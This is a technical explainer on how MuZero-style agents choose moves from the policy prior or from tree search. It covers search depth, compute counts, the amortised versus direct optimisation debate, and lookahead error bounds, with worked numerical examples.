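# Acting on the policy prior or searching ahead in MuZero-style agents: how search depth matters and where the computation happens

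## How a MuZero agent chooses a move with and without search

MuZero, an algorithm from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learns to play board games and video games without being given their rules. It trains a neural network to predict the reward for a move, the likely next moves and how well the game will eventually turn out. A trained agent can choose a move in two ways. It can play directly from the network's output after a forward pass (a single run from input to output), or it can first search, using the network to predict the results of many possible sequences of moves, and then choose a move based on those predictions. The two methods often agree. When they disagree, the difference shows how much search adds to the decision and how much the network had already computed before the search.

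Both ways of playing use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns from experience to collect more of them. In the common notation, which Bista (2026) uses in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, s is a state of the environment, a is an action and r is a reward. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. A value function V gives the expected total reward from a state onward, and Q gives the expected total after a particular first action in that state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. With γ at 0.997, MuZero's setting for Atari video games, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 74% of its full value. Board games need no discount, since the only reward is the result, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for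 a loss.

An agent can play using only a policy by always taking the most probable move. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) expects this to produce "a very decent player". An agent can also play using only a value function, if it can compare the positions its moves lead to. AlphaZero and MuZero combine both through a tree search.

### From given rules to a learned model

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. Its search then tries out lines of play. The search needs a simulator of the game's rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves at each point in the search tree, and recognise when the game is over (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a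 Learned Model*).

MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned network. It uses the real game's list of legal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value there. With these changes, MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on Atari.

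The learned model consists of three functions, which share one set of trained weights θ.

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), a grid of numbers that represents the current position. For Go, h reads the last eight board positions and outputs a 19×19 grid with 256 numbers at each point. For Atari, it reads the last 32 screen images, each 96×96, and the actions that led to them, and compresses them to a 6×6 grid, also with 256 numbers at each point.

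The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a move, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), where k counts imagined moves from the real position. Because g can take its own output state as input, the agent can apply it repeatedly to follow a line of play. The function is deterministic, so the same state and move always give the same result. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) describes a later variant that adds chance outcomes, which dice games like backgammon require.

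The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

MuZero's training only requires a latent state to support good predictions of policy, value and reward, a property known as value equivalence. The state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so a line of imagined play is a sequence of number grids that may be impossible to turn back into pictures of the game.

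### Acting from the policy prior

Without search, the agent runs h and f once each to choose a move. It feeds its observations to h to get s⁰, then feeds s⁰ to f to get the move probabilities p⁰ and the value estimate v⁰. It sets the probability of any illegal move to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and picks a move using these probabilities. It doesn't use v⁰ to choose, and it never runs the dynamics function g, so it computes no imagined positions.

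The probabilities p⁰ are the policy prior. "Prior" here means "before the search", and Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it does not have its usual Bayesian meaning. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) uses the same term and reserves "behavior policy" for the choice MuZero makes after searching.

An agent that acts on the policy prior without search can choose its move in two ways, and experiments differ on which they use. It can take the most probable move, as in the tests of the raw network in the supplement to the journal version of the MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. Or it can sample a move according to the probabilities, as Hamrick and colleagues do. If the prior gives 0.8 to one move and 0.2 to another, an agent that samples plays the second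 move one time in five, while an agent that takes the most probable move never plays it.

### Acting from a search

To choose a move with search, the agent also starts by computing s⁰ and p⁰. It then uses s⁰ as the root of a tree, which it grows by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each node holds a latent state and each edge represents a move. The name comes from older Go programs, which evaluated a position by playing random moves from it until the game ended. MuZero uses the value estimate from f instead.

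The search runs a series of simulations, each a pass from the root down to a new leaf and back up. The search budget B is the number of simulations allowed per move. Every edge stores a visit count N(s, a), an average value Q(s, a) and the prior probability P(s, a) that f gave to the move. It also stores the reward and next state that g computed, so that g need not compute them again.

A simulation begins with selection. From the root, the search repeatedly follows the edge with the highest score until it comes to a move that has no node yet. The score comes from a rule called pUCT (an upper confidence bound that includes the prior). Write N(s) for the total visits to all moves from s. Then

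score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for exploration. It is proportional to the prior, it shrinks each time the search tries the move, and it slowly grows while the search is busy with the alternatives. Early on, then, the prior largely decides where the search goes, and later the values take over.

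The logarithm has little effect at ordinary search budgets, adding about 0.04 to c₁ = 1.25 after 800 visits, so Schrittwieser's *MuZero Intuition* drops it and keeps only c₁. Two recent extensions of MuZero, *TransZero* (2025) and *OptionZero* (2025), also describe a single exploration constant.

MuZero rescales Q to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. Without this, a Q measured in game points would outweigh the prior, which is never larger than one; an Atari score may be 21 in one game and over a million in another. A move without visits has Q = 0. On the first simulation N(s) is also zero, so the formula gives every move at the root a score of zero and a tie-break decides. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search of one simulation as play by the policy network alone, which is right only if the tie-break picks the move with the highest prior.

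When the search chooses a move whose result it has not yet computed, it expands the tree. It runs g once to get the reward and the new latent state, runs f once on that state, and adds the new node. The node's edges start with no visits, zero value and the priors from f. A complete search takes one run of h, at most B runs of g and at most B + 1 runs of f. With 800 simulations, that is about 1,600 network evaluations, compared with two for acting on the prior.

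Backup carries the result towards the root. If the new leaf lies at depth l and has value estimate vˡ, each node at depth k on the path receives the return

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

that is, the predicted rewards between that node and the leaf, plus the leaf's value estimate, all discounted. The edge leading into the node folds Gᵏ into its running average Q and adds one to its count N. When Mononofu's pseudocode scores a move, it also adds the reward predicted for the move itself. In a two-player game it flips the sign at alternate levels, since what is good for one side is bad for the other.

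After B simulations the agent looks only at the visit counts at the root. They define the search policy:

π(a) = N(s⁰, a)^(1/T) / Σ N(s⁰, b)^(1/T), with the sum over all moves b

The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited move. At T = 1, the agent picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and as T approaches zero, it always picks the most visited move. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as training went on when generating Atari training games.

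The agent chooses by visit count rather than by the value the tree holds for each move (Q), because a move visited only once can have a high Q from a single over-optimistic estimate. If the high value is accurate, the selection rule keeps sending simulations back to that move, and its visit count rises.

According to the description of *Mctx*, Google DeepMind's software library of these search algorithms, priors reduce the breadth of the tree by steering the search to a few moves at each node, and value functions reduce its depth by replacing the unsearched rest of a line with an estimate.

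### How the search trains the prior

The two ways of acting are connected because the prior learns from data that the search produces. During training, the agent plays games with search switched on, and at each real step t it stores the observation, the action, the reward uₜ, the search policy πₜ and the search value νₜ, which is the visit-weighted average of the root's Q values.

A separate process draws stretches of these games and trains the network on them. It runs h on the observations up to step t, then applies g K times in a row, feeding in the moves that the agent really played. K is the unroll length, and the original MuZero uses five. This yields K + 1 latent states, and f makes its predictions from each. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss

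lₜ(θ) = Σ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ)] for k = 0 to K, plus Σ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) for k = 1 to K, plus c‖θ‖²

The reward sum starts at k = 1 because g predicts no reward before the first imagined move. (The 2019 preprint starts all three sums at zero; the journal version uses the form above.) The last term discourages large weights. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the discounted search value at the end of them. No term compares a latent state with the real board or screen, so g learns only through its own reward predictions and the predictions f makes from its output.

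The policy term ℓᵖ is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a) between the search policy π and the network's prior p, and it is smallest when p equals π. Each update therefore moves the prior towards the search policy for the same position. With a better prior, the next search can spend its simulations on better moves and so produce a better training target. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes this as two nested processes, an inner search that improves the policy locally and an outer process that trains the network on the improvement.

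A reader commenting on *MuZero Intuition* pointed out that this seems circular, because both sides of the policy loss come from the same network. Schrittwieser replied that the search combines many value estimates, which makes its policy better than the raw one. The values are also based on information from outside the network, since z and u contain rewards and results from real play.

MuZero can also renew its training targets without playing new games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches stored positions again with the latest weights and uses the resulting policies as targets in 80% of its updates. The stored observations, moves and rewards don't change.

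A MuZero agent may search during training and then play from the prior alone, or train without search and then search during play. "MuZero without search" can mean a network that learned from searches but no longer runs them, or one that had little search to learn from. These are very different agents, and Hamrick and colleagues built separate versions of MuZero to distinguish between them.

### Unroll length, depth limit, budget and depth reached

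Four numbers describe how far a MuZero agent looks ahead, and discussions of "search depth" often run them together.

The unroll length K is the number of times in a row that the learner applies g when it computes the training loss. K does not limit the search, which may apply g twenty times along one line even if training never applied it more than five times in a row.

The depth limit D is the largest number of imagined moves from the root that the search tree may reach. The original MuZero sets no limit. Hamrick and colleagues, who write the limit as D with the subscript "tree", impose it by stopping any simulation that reaches a node at depth D. The simulation adds nothing to the tree and backs up that node's value estimate again. In some texts, "tree depth K" means D, not the unroll length. The depth limit and the unroll length can differ in a single agent. For example, one version that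 Hamrick and colleagues trained computes its learning targets with D = 1, although its model learns to predict five steps ahead.

The budget B is the number of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari, and Mononofu's backgammon settings allow 1,600. Without a depth limit, each simulation normally adds one node, so B is also the size of the tree below the root. With a limit, the tree can have fewer than B nodes. If D = 1 and there are two legal moves, the tree is full after two nodes, and the remaining simulations can only revisit them.

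Leaf depth results from the search rather than from a setting, and it depends on B, the number of moves available, and how strongly the priors and values favour a few of them. An empty Go board has 362 moves, counting the pass. If 800 simulations were spread as evenly as possible, they would put 362 nodes at depth one and 438 at depth two, while 800 simulations along a single line would reach depth 800. Real searches fall between these extremes, and leaves of the same tree lie at different depths. The journal supplement therefore plots leaf depth as a distribution, with a median and percentile bands, and marks the five-step unroll length for comparison. Leaves deeper than five steps depend on more consecutive runs of g than training used.

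Raising the budget B usually deepens the tree somewhat, but it also widens the tree and gives the value estimates more time to outweigh the prior, so it is not equivalent to raising the depth D.

### A worked example

A small case shows how these settings can change the move. Suppose a one-player game offers two moves, L and R, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. There are no rewards along the way and the discount is 1, so each simulation simply backs up the value estimate of its leaf. Leave out the rescaling of Q and the tiny logarithm, keep the exploration constant at 1.25, and break the first tie in favour of L. With N simulations done so far, the scores at the root are

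score(L) = Q(L) + √N / (1 + N(L))

score(R) = Q(R) + 0.25 · √N / (1 + N(R))

since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

Let L be a move that looks good at first but turns out badly, like a maze corridor that heads toward the exit but is a dead end. Successive simulations along L go deeper and back up values of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. Let R be a move that looks slightly worse at first. The first simulation along R backs up 0.3, and every later one backs up 0.5.

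An agent that acts from the prior by taking the most probable move plays L, and none of these values enters into it.

If the agent now runs 12 simulations with D = 1, each one stops at the position directly after the move. The network is deterministic, so every simulation of L returns 0.4 and every simulation of R returns 0.3.

| Simulation | Score of L | Score of R | Move tried | Value backed up | Visits, L–R |
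|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | L (tie) | 0.4 | 1–0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.250 | L | 0.4 | 2–0 |
| 3 | 0.871 | 0.354 | L | 0.4 | 3–0 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.433 | L | 0.4 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.500 | L | 0.4 | 5–0 |
| 6 | 0.773 | 0.559 | L | 0.4 | 6–0 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.612 | L | 0.4 | 7–0 |
| 8 | 0.731 | 0.661 | L | 0.4 | 8–0 |
| 9 | 0.714 | 0.707 | L | 0.4 | 9–0 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.750 | R | 0.3 | 9–1 |
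| 11 | 0.716 | 0.695 | L | 0.4 | 10–1 |
| 12 | 0.702 | 0.715 | R | 0.3 | 10–2 |

The search first tries R on the tenth simulation, when R's exploration bonus has grown large enough. The trial gives 0.3, which is worse than L's 0.4, and the search ends with 10 visits to L and 2 to R. The agent plays L, as it would have without searching.

With the same budget and no depth limit, each new simulation goes beyond the positions already in the tree.

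| Simulation | Score of L | Score of R | Move tried | Value backed up | Visits, L–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | L (tie) | 0.4 | 1–0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.250 | L | 0.1 | 2–0 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.354 | L | −0.2 | 3–0 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.433 | L | −0.3 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | R | 0.3 | 4–1 |
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.580 | R | 0.5 | 4–2 |
| 7 | 0.490 | 0.604 | R | 0.5 | 4–3 |
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.599 | R | 0.5 | 4–4 |
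| 9 | 0.566 | 0.591 | R | 0.5 | 4–5 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.585 | L | −0.3 | 5–5 |
| 11 | 0.467 | 0.592 | R | 0.5 | 5–6 |
| 12 | 0.493 | 0.585 | R | 0.5 | 5–7 |

Lower values further along L pull its average down from 0.4 to zero within four simulations, so the search first tries R on the fifth. R then has the higher score for most of the remaining simulations, and the search ends with 5 visits to L and 7 to R. If the agent picks the most visited move, it now plays R, which also has the higher average value, about 0.47 against −0.06 for L. The tree holds twelve nodes, seven of them along R, so no leaf is more than seven moves from the root.

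The search also needed enough simulations. With a budget of four, the search without a depth limit would have spent every simulation on L and returned L with certainty, which is more extreme than the prior's 0.8. R first leads after nine simulations, loses the lead at ten and regains it at eleven. Hamrick and colleagues note that MuZero's visit counts make poor training targets when there are few visits, and in their experiments on simulation budget they replaced the counts with a target computed from the prior and the Q values.

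The same counts would then be used to train the network. At temperature 1, the unlimited search sets a target of 0.42 for L and 0.58 for R, and a network that fitted this target exactly would choose R in one forward pass, without search. The search with D = 1 sets a target of 0.83 for L, which would slightly increase the prior probability of the wrong move.

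## Where the computation behind a move takes place

In the worked example, one agent chose R after a search, and a network trained on that search could choose R without searching. The computation behind the move happens at different times and in different parts of the system for the two agents. For MuZero in Go, much of that computation is easy to count.

### Counting the blocks

MuZero's board-game networks consist mainly of residual blocks. Each block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output the network adds to the block's input, so the block only has to compute a change. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave h and g 16 blocks each. The prediction function f is much smaller, with one or two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. In Go every block works on a grid of the same size, so all blocks cost about the same. (In Atari they don't, because h starts on larger grids than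 g uses.)

A move from the policy prior takes 16 blocks plus the output layers in f. A search of 800 simulations takes 16 blocks for the root and up to 16 more for each simulation, for a total of up to 16 + 800 × 16 = 12,816 blocks, or 801 times as many as the policy prior. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks and evaluates the root and every new position from scratch, so the same search takes up to 801 × 20 = 16,020 blocks.

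| How the agent chooses | Blocks in total | Blocks in the chain behind one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, policy prior | 16 | 16 |
| MuZero, 800 simulations | 12,816 | 16(1 + d) at depth d |
| AlphaZero, 800 simulations | 16,020 | 20 at any depth |

The last column matters for search depth. The root's latent state s⁰ comes out of 16 blocks. g applies 16 more to s⁰ to get the state after one imagined move, and another 16 for each further move. A latent state at depth d therefore comes out of a chain of 16(1 + d) blocks, which is 96 blocks at depth five and 336 at depth twenty. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) describes the same structure as one larger computation graph, made by chaining the three networks along a sequence of moves.

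Widening the search tree adds computation without lengthening the chain of sequential steps. Trying all 362 moves on an empty Go board requires running 5,792 blocks of g, but each resulting state is computed through only 32 blocks in sequence. Deepening the tree allows longer calculations, in which each step can build on the one before.

AlphaZero gets no longer chains from depth, since its network starts again from the simulator's board at every node.

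### Why the simulations run in sequence

Branches also depend on each other, because each simulation chooses its path using scores that the previous simulation changed. In the worked example, the search turned to R only because of the results of four simulations along L, so it had to wait for them. A plain implementation therefore runs its network evaluations one after another, even when the tree is wide and shallow. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), a software framework for training AlphaZero and MuZero, keeps graphics cards busy by playing many games at once and evaluating one leaf from each search together, but each search still runs one simulation at a time.

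Very little information passes between branches, though. The function g passes the whole latent state (19 × 19 × 256 = 92,416 numbers in Go) from parent to child. One branch affects another only through its backed-up values, which change the averages, visit counts and the range used for rescaling. The latent state after R depends only on s⁰ and the move R, not on anything the search found along L. So a bad result along L can send the search to R, but it can't help the network evaluate R. If the search finds in one branch that a group of stones can't be saved, it has to find this again in the next.

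*TransZero* removes most of the waiting. Its dynamics function is a transformer, a type of network that can process many inputs at once, and a mask limits each imagined move to information from the moves leading up to it. TransZero also replaces visit counts with an estimate of each value's variance, which doesn't require the search to add nodes one by one. Together, these changes let a single simulation add a whole subtree.

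On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, TransZero ran two simulations per move, each adding 84 nodes on average, while MuZero ran 50 simulations. Both reached an average reward of 220, but TransZero took about an eleventh of the time. On a small grid world with lava to avoid, TransZero ran four simulations per move and reached a final reward of 8.4, while MuZero ran 25 and reached 8.5.

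In this design an imagined state goes through the same number of transformer layers at any depth in the tree, so the growing chain of blocks comes from MuZero's recurrent g and not from tree search itself. But both tasks are easy, so the results don't show whether a Go program would lose strength without the longer chains.

### What an observer can read in each place

The computation behind a move can take place in the layers of a forward pass, in the nodes and statistics of the search tree, or in earlier training, whose results are stored in the weights. A move chosen by search draws on all three, but a move taken directly from the policy prior uses no tree. This difference matters when explaining why the agent played a particular move.

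A forward pass leaves only activations, the numbers each layer outputs. For Go, h produces 92,416 of them after every block, about 1.5 million over the 16 blocks, and f turns the last set into 362 move probabilities and a value estimate. These numbers include no list of the moves the network considered. The layers may compute something about future moves (learned look-ahead), or they may only match patterns associated with good moves in training. The output looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires separate experiments on the activations.

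The tree is much easier to read. An observer can see from its lines of moves and stored statistics that the agent searched R, how often it did so, and what it predicted would follow. The record is also reliable in one important respect, because the agent uses a fixed rule to choose its move from the visit counts at the root. No such fixed rule connects a language model's written reasoning to its answer.

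The search tree doesn't show how its value estimates were computed, because each comes from an opaque forward pass. The latent states are also hard to interpret, since training assigns them no meaning of their own. In Go, an observer can replay the moves on a real board to find the true position at a node, but the latent state may represent something different.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made the latent states visible by training MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns a latent state back into a board or screen. The decoder did not weaken play in 9×9 Go or in Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row. They drew part of a Gomoku search tree with the real and decoded boards side by side at each node. The two boards matched for legal positions, but the decoded board was blurred for impossible ones, such as a stone placed on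 an occupied point.

One line in that tree continued after Black had won, and White completed a row of five as well. The value estimate still favoured Black, which was correct because Black had already won, but someone reading only the moves might think the agent had overlooked White's row. The decoded boards also blur as the imagined line gets longer. Training included the decoder's loss, which may have made the latent states more readable than those of an ordinary MuZero.

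Most of the computation happens during training, and this part is the hardest to trace from a particular move. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games with search and only 16 to train the network on the results. Training ran through a million batches of 2,048 positions, or about two billion draws. Each draw included search policies as targets for that position and the five after it, and each policy took 800 simulations to produce.

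When the trained agent plays from the prior, it uses 16 blocks whose weights summarize the results of the searches run during training. An observer who saved the training games could look up the old search statistics, but could not trace a particular weight to a particular search. The training program keeps only the latest million games.

### The caching suggestion

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although it used 16 residual blocks for each evaluation in the search tree and AlphaZero used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero "may be caching its computation in the search tree", and that each further application of the dynamics function g gives it a deeper understanding of the position.

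The block count makes this plausible. A MuZero prediction one move below the root has already passed through 32 blocks. If h has computed that a group of stones is safe, g can pass that result on in the latent state and use its own blocks for something else, while AlphaZero has to recompute it at every node. Training also favours latent states that carry useful partial results forward, because the loss on later predictions is backpropagated through every earlier run of g.

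Still, the comparison of 16 blocks with 20 is weak evidence. MuZero's advantage was small, and other differences between the two programs could account for it. Because h and g have separate blocks, MuZero has 32 blocks' worth of weights to AlphaZero's 20, even though it computes less at each node. It also trains on predictions up to five moves ahead, which might improve the network whether or not the search reuses any computation.

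In MiniZero, Wu and colleagues gave AlphaZero's network, MuZero's h and MuZero's g three blocks each. A MuZero prediction at depth one therefore uses six blocks in sequence, compared with three for an AlphaZero prediction. They trained both programs with 200 simulations per move and tested them with 400. MuZero was about as strong as AlphaZero in 9×9 Go and clearly weaker in 8×8 Othello, although one would expect such a small network to gain a lot from a longer chain of blocks.

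Wu and colleagues think g has trouble with Othello because a single move can flip pieces all over the board. If so, caching could still help, but errors in the learned model might cancel the gain. Their results are also mixed for the Gumbel variants of both programs, which are designed to learn from few simulations. In 9×9 Go, the MuZero variant beat the AlphaZero variant when both trained with 16 simulations per move, but when trained with two, it was the weakest of the six agents tested.

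A direct test would use a single trained MuZero and reach the same position in two ways, by running g along the moves and by running h on the real board. If caching helps, the prediction from the longer chain, through g, should more often be closer to the final result. Comparing whole programs can't separate that effect from the others.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The contrast between searching now and having learned from earlier searches also exists outside games. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) calls the first direct optimisation and the second amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer to the situation in front of it, and it can search further with more computing time. An amortised optimiser learns a function from many examples of situations and good answers, then applies it to new situations with little computation.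 It is called "amortised" because the large amount of computation used for learning is spread over all the later uses.

Millidge's own formula for the direct case is confusing, as a commenter pointed out, because it compares a probability distribution over answers with a joint distribution over answers and data. The commenter proposed a simpler pair of definitions. For a situation x, a set A of available answers and a loss L that is low for good answers, they are

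direct: g(x) = the y in A with the lowest L(y)

amortised: g(x) = f_φ(x), where φ minimises the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over examples (x, y) in a dataset D

Here g stands for the whole system and f_φ for its learned function, not for MuZero's functions of the same names. MuZero's policy training fits the second definition well. Each x is a position, y is the search policy for that position, and L is the cross-entropy.

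The search is only partly direct because it relies on learned components. Millidge notes that programs like AlphaGo use a learned policy and a learned value, and MuZero adds a learned model of the game, g. Even with unlimited simulations, MuZero's search could at most find the best move according to g, which may not be the best move in the real game.

Millidge expects amortised optimisers to be safer and more predictable than direct ones, because they should stay close to their training data unless they generalise badly. A direct optimiser with enough computing time can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before.

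Several commenters objected. One argued that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires, and that a feed-forward network may well contain one. Millidge had allowed for this possibility in a postscript, but thought that having a fixed number of layers and no loops makes it difficult for a network to do powerful search internally. Another commenter replied that goal-directed behaviour does not prove internal search, because enough training could produce heuristics with the same effect.

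Another objection is to Millidge's claim that, with infinite computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best answer while an amortised one only models its data perfectly. A commenter asked what happens if the extra power goes into producing data. The dataset would then eventually include whatever a direct optimiser would have found, and the amortised agent would learn it. This applies to MuZero because its policy targets come from its own searches. More search during training changes what the prior learns, so staying "close to the training data" puts no fixed limit on how the prior will play.

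### Search or network: a dispute on LessWrong

Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued at length about how much of the strength of programs like AlphaZero comes from search. The argument began with Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), which used tree search as an example of something that neural networks do badly. AlphaZero searches because engineers wrote a search program for it. A general-purpose recurrent network could in principle learn to run the same algorithm, but Byrnes thought it would have to imitate a serial computer on parallel hardware and run the search on that, perhaps a million times less efficiently. Byrnes also argued that a fixed number of layers limits how long a network can compute, while a search can keep running. Byrnes stated these views with very low confidence, and a note added to the post in 2023 warns readers not to assume that Byrnes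 still holds them.

The essayist gwern replied that a strong player may not need search at all. The policy networks of AlphaZero and MuZero are strong without it, and they improve greatly during training. Returns from extra simulations fall off steeply, which suggests that search mostly corrects occasional errors in which the network's top-ranked move fails a few moves later. On this view, nearly all of the agent's playing strength comes from the network. gwern was willing to bet that a larger MuZero, playing from its policy alone, could match MuZero with search if given ten to a thousand times more computing power.

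gwern also pointed to TreeQN, a network whose layers are themselves arranged as a search tree over a learned model, as proof that networks can search without an enormous slowdown. Byrnes accepted part of this and narrowed the claim: any particular architecture will be very inefficient at some kinds of processing. But Byrnes noted that people had put the tree into TreeQN's code. The example doesn't show that an ordinary network would discover tree search through training.

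Another commenter challenged the premise that the networks are strong enough on their own. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was much weaker without search, and Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero without search played 9×9 Go worse than a bot of strong amateur level. If search only corrected a few blind spots, removing it should not weaken the agents so much.

The block count can't settle this, because the network always does nearly all the computation, even when the search changes every move. All 12,816 blocks behind a searched move belong to the network, and the search program only looks up, compares and averages numbers. The commenter and gwern are also making different claims, since the commenter is describing a given network, which may lose a lot when it plays without search, and gwern is betting on a larger network with more training, which might make up the loss. Removing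 the search from a trained agent tests the commenter's claim, but testing gwern's also requires a larger network.

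## Mathematical results on how far to look ahead

The dispute over search depends partly on how much an agent can gain by looking further ahead. Mathematics gives definite answers for simplified agents. The simplest agent uses an exact model of the game to try every line of play to a fixed depth, and relies on a value estimate for everything after that. Searching deeper never weakens this agent's performance guarantee, but often improves it very little. With learned models, uneven value estimates or averaging, searching deeper can make an agent's choice worse.

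### The h-step greedy policy

An agent that looks h moves ahead considers every sequence of h moves. For each one it adds up the discounted rewards and the discounted value estimate of the final position:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰv(sₕ)

It then plays the first move of the best sequence. This rule is the h-step greedy policy for the value estimate v. (Here h is a number of moves, not MuZero's representation function.)

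Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule with the Bellman operator T, which replaces the value of each position with the best result one move ahead:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

where s′ is the position after move a. If the game involves chance, v(s′) becomes an average over the possible next positions. Looking h moves ahead with v is equivalent to looking one move ahead with Tʰ⁻¹v, the estimate after h − 1 applications of T.

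Suppose v differs from the true optimal value v* by at most ε in any position. The rewards are exact, so r + γv(s′) is wrong by at most γε, and taking the best over all moves can't increase the largest error. One application of T therefore leaves an error of at most γε, and h applications give

‖v* − Tʰv‖ ≤ γʰ‖v* − v‖

where the double bars mean the largest error over all positions. Mathematicians call T a contraction because it brings any estimate closer to v*.

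How much searching deeper shrinks the bound depends on the discount. At 0.997, MuZero's setting for Atari, five steps reduce the bound to 98.5% of its original size and fifty reduce it to 86%. Halving it takes 231 steps. At 0.9, five steps reduce it to 59% and fifty to about 0.5%. Board games have no discount, so γʰ is always 1 and the bound doesn't shrink until the search reaches the end of the game. These are worst cases, and a search can improve play by far more than the bound guarantees, for example when a five-move search finds a forced win.

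By the same argument, an agent that searches afresh at every move has an expected total reward at most 2γʰε/(1 − γ) below the optimum. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 18ε for one step of lookahead and about 11.8ε for five.

If the value function is exact, the agent only needs to look one step ahead and compare the positions after each move. Since Tv* = v*, applying T any number of times returns the same values, so searching fifty steps leads to the same choice as searching one. Deeper search can only help by correcting errors in the value estimate, and some errors don't affect the choice. Efroni and colleagues use the fact that adding the same constant to every value leaves the greedy choice unchanged, so an agent whose network overestimates every value by the same amount still picks the right move.

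Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. The first three moves of a Go game can already be played in about 47 million ways. MCTS explores only some of the possible lines, so Jiang, Ekwedike and Liu (2018) assume in *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* that, with enough simulations, a search limited to depth d comes within a chosen tolerance of Tᵈv with high probability. MuZero fits this assumption only loosely because it backs up averages rather than maxima, and the two agree only once most simulations follow the best line.

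### Learning from the values inside the tree

During training, the agent also has to update v, and a deeper search can cause problems with this update. A natural method is to choose each move by searching h moves ahead and to play m moves this way. The new value of the starting position is then the m rewards plus γᵐ times the old estimate of the position reached. Efroni and colleagues proved that the largest error in v after this update can be as large as (γᵐ + γʰ) times the largest error before it. With γ = 0.997, h = 5 and m = 10, the factor is 1.96, so one update could almost double the largest error.

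The proof that the bound is tight uses a game with four states. For example, with γ = 0.9, h = 2 and m = 1, moving up from the start gives a reward of 1 now and at every later step, for a discounted total of 10. Moving right gives a reward of 1.9 once and then nothing. The old estimate is 0 everywhere except in the state to the right of the start, where it is −10 although the true value is 0. The largest error is therefore 10.

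A two-step search gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for up. It also gives 1.9 for right, because it passes through the badly estimated state to one with the correct value of 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right. The update then uses the old estimate of −10 for the next state, which gives 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1, and the error at the start is now 17.1.

The search had already computed the correct value of that middle state, but the update did not use it. Efroni and colleagues fix this by replacing the old v in the update with Tʰ⁻¹v, the values the search computed for the root's children. In the example, the new value becomes 1.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.9, with an error of 8.1, which is γ² times the original 10. This method shrinks the error by a factor of γʰ per round for every choice of m. Backing up the root's search value is a close variant.

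The simpler method can still work without the guarantee. In the four-state game it recovers in the next round, when the search gives 2.71 for up and 1.9 for right, and the largest error drops to 8.1. Efroni and colleagues did not prove that the method ever fails to converge, and it did converge in their noiseless tests. They ran those tests on small grid worlds with a discount of 0.97 and counted simulator calls until the values were almost exact. For h above 1, the simpler method needed up to ten times as many calls. The gap narrowed as m grew, because γᵐ shrinks and the old estimate matters less.

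They suggest that AlphaGo Zero could improve by backing up its search values. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero learns values from the final results of games, as MuZero does in board games. These targets contain no earlier value estimate, so training on them resembles using a very large m, where the two methods coincide. MuZero's Atari target does include an estimate, but it uses the search value rather than the network's raw value, so MuZero already does something close to what they suggest.

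### Lookahead with gradual policy changes

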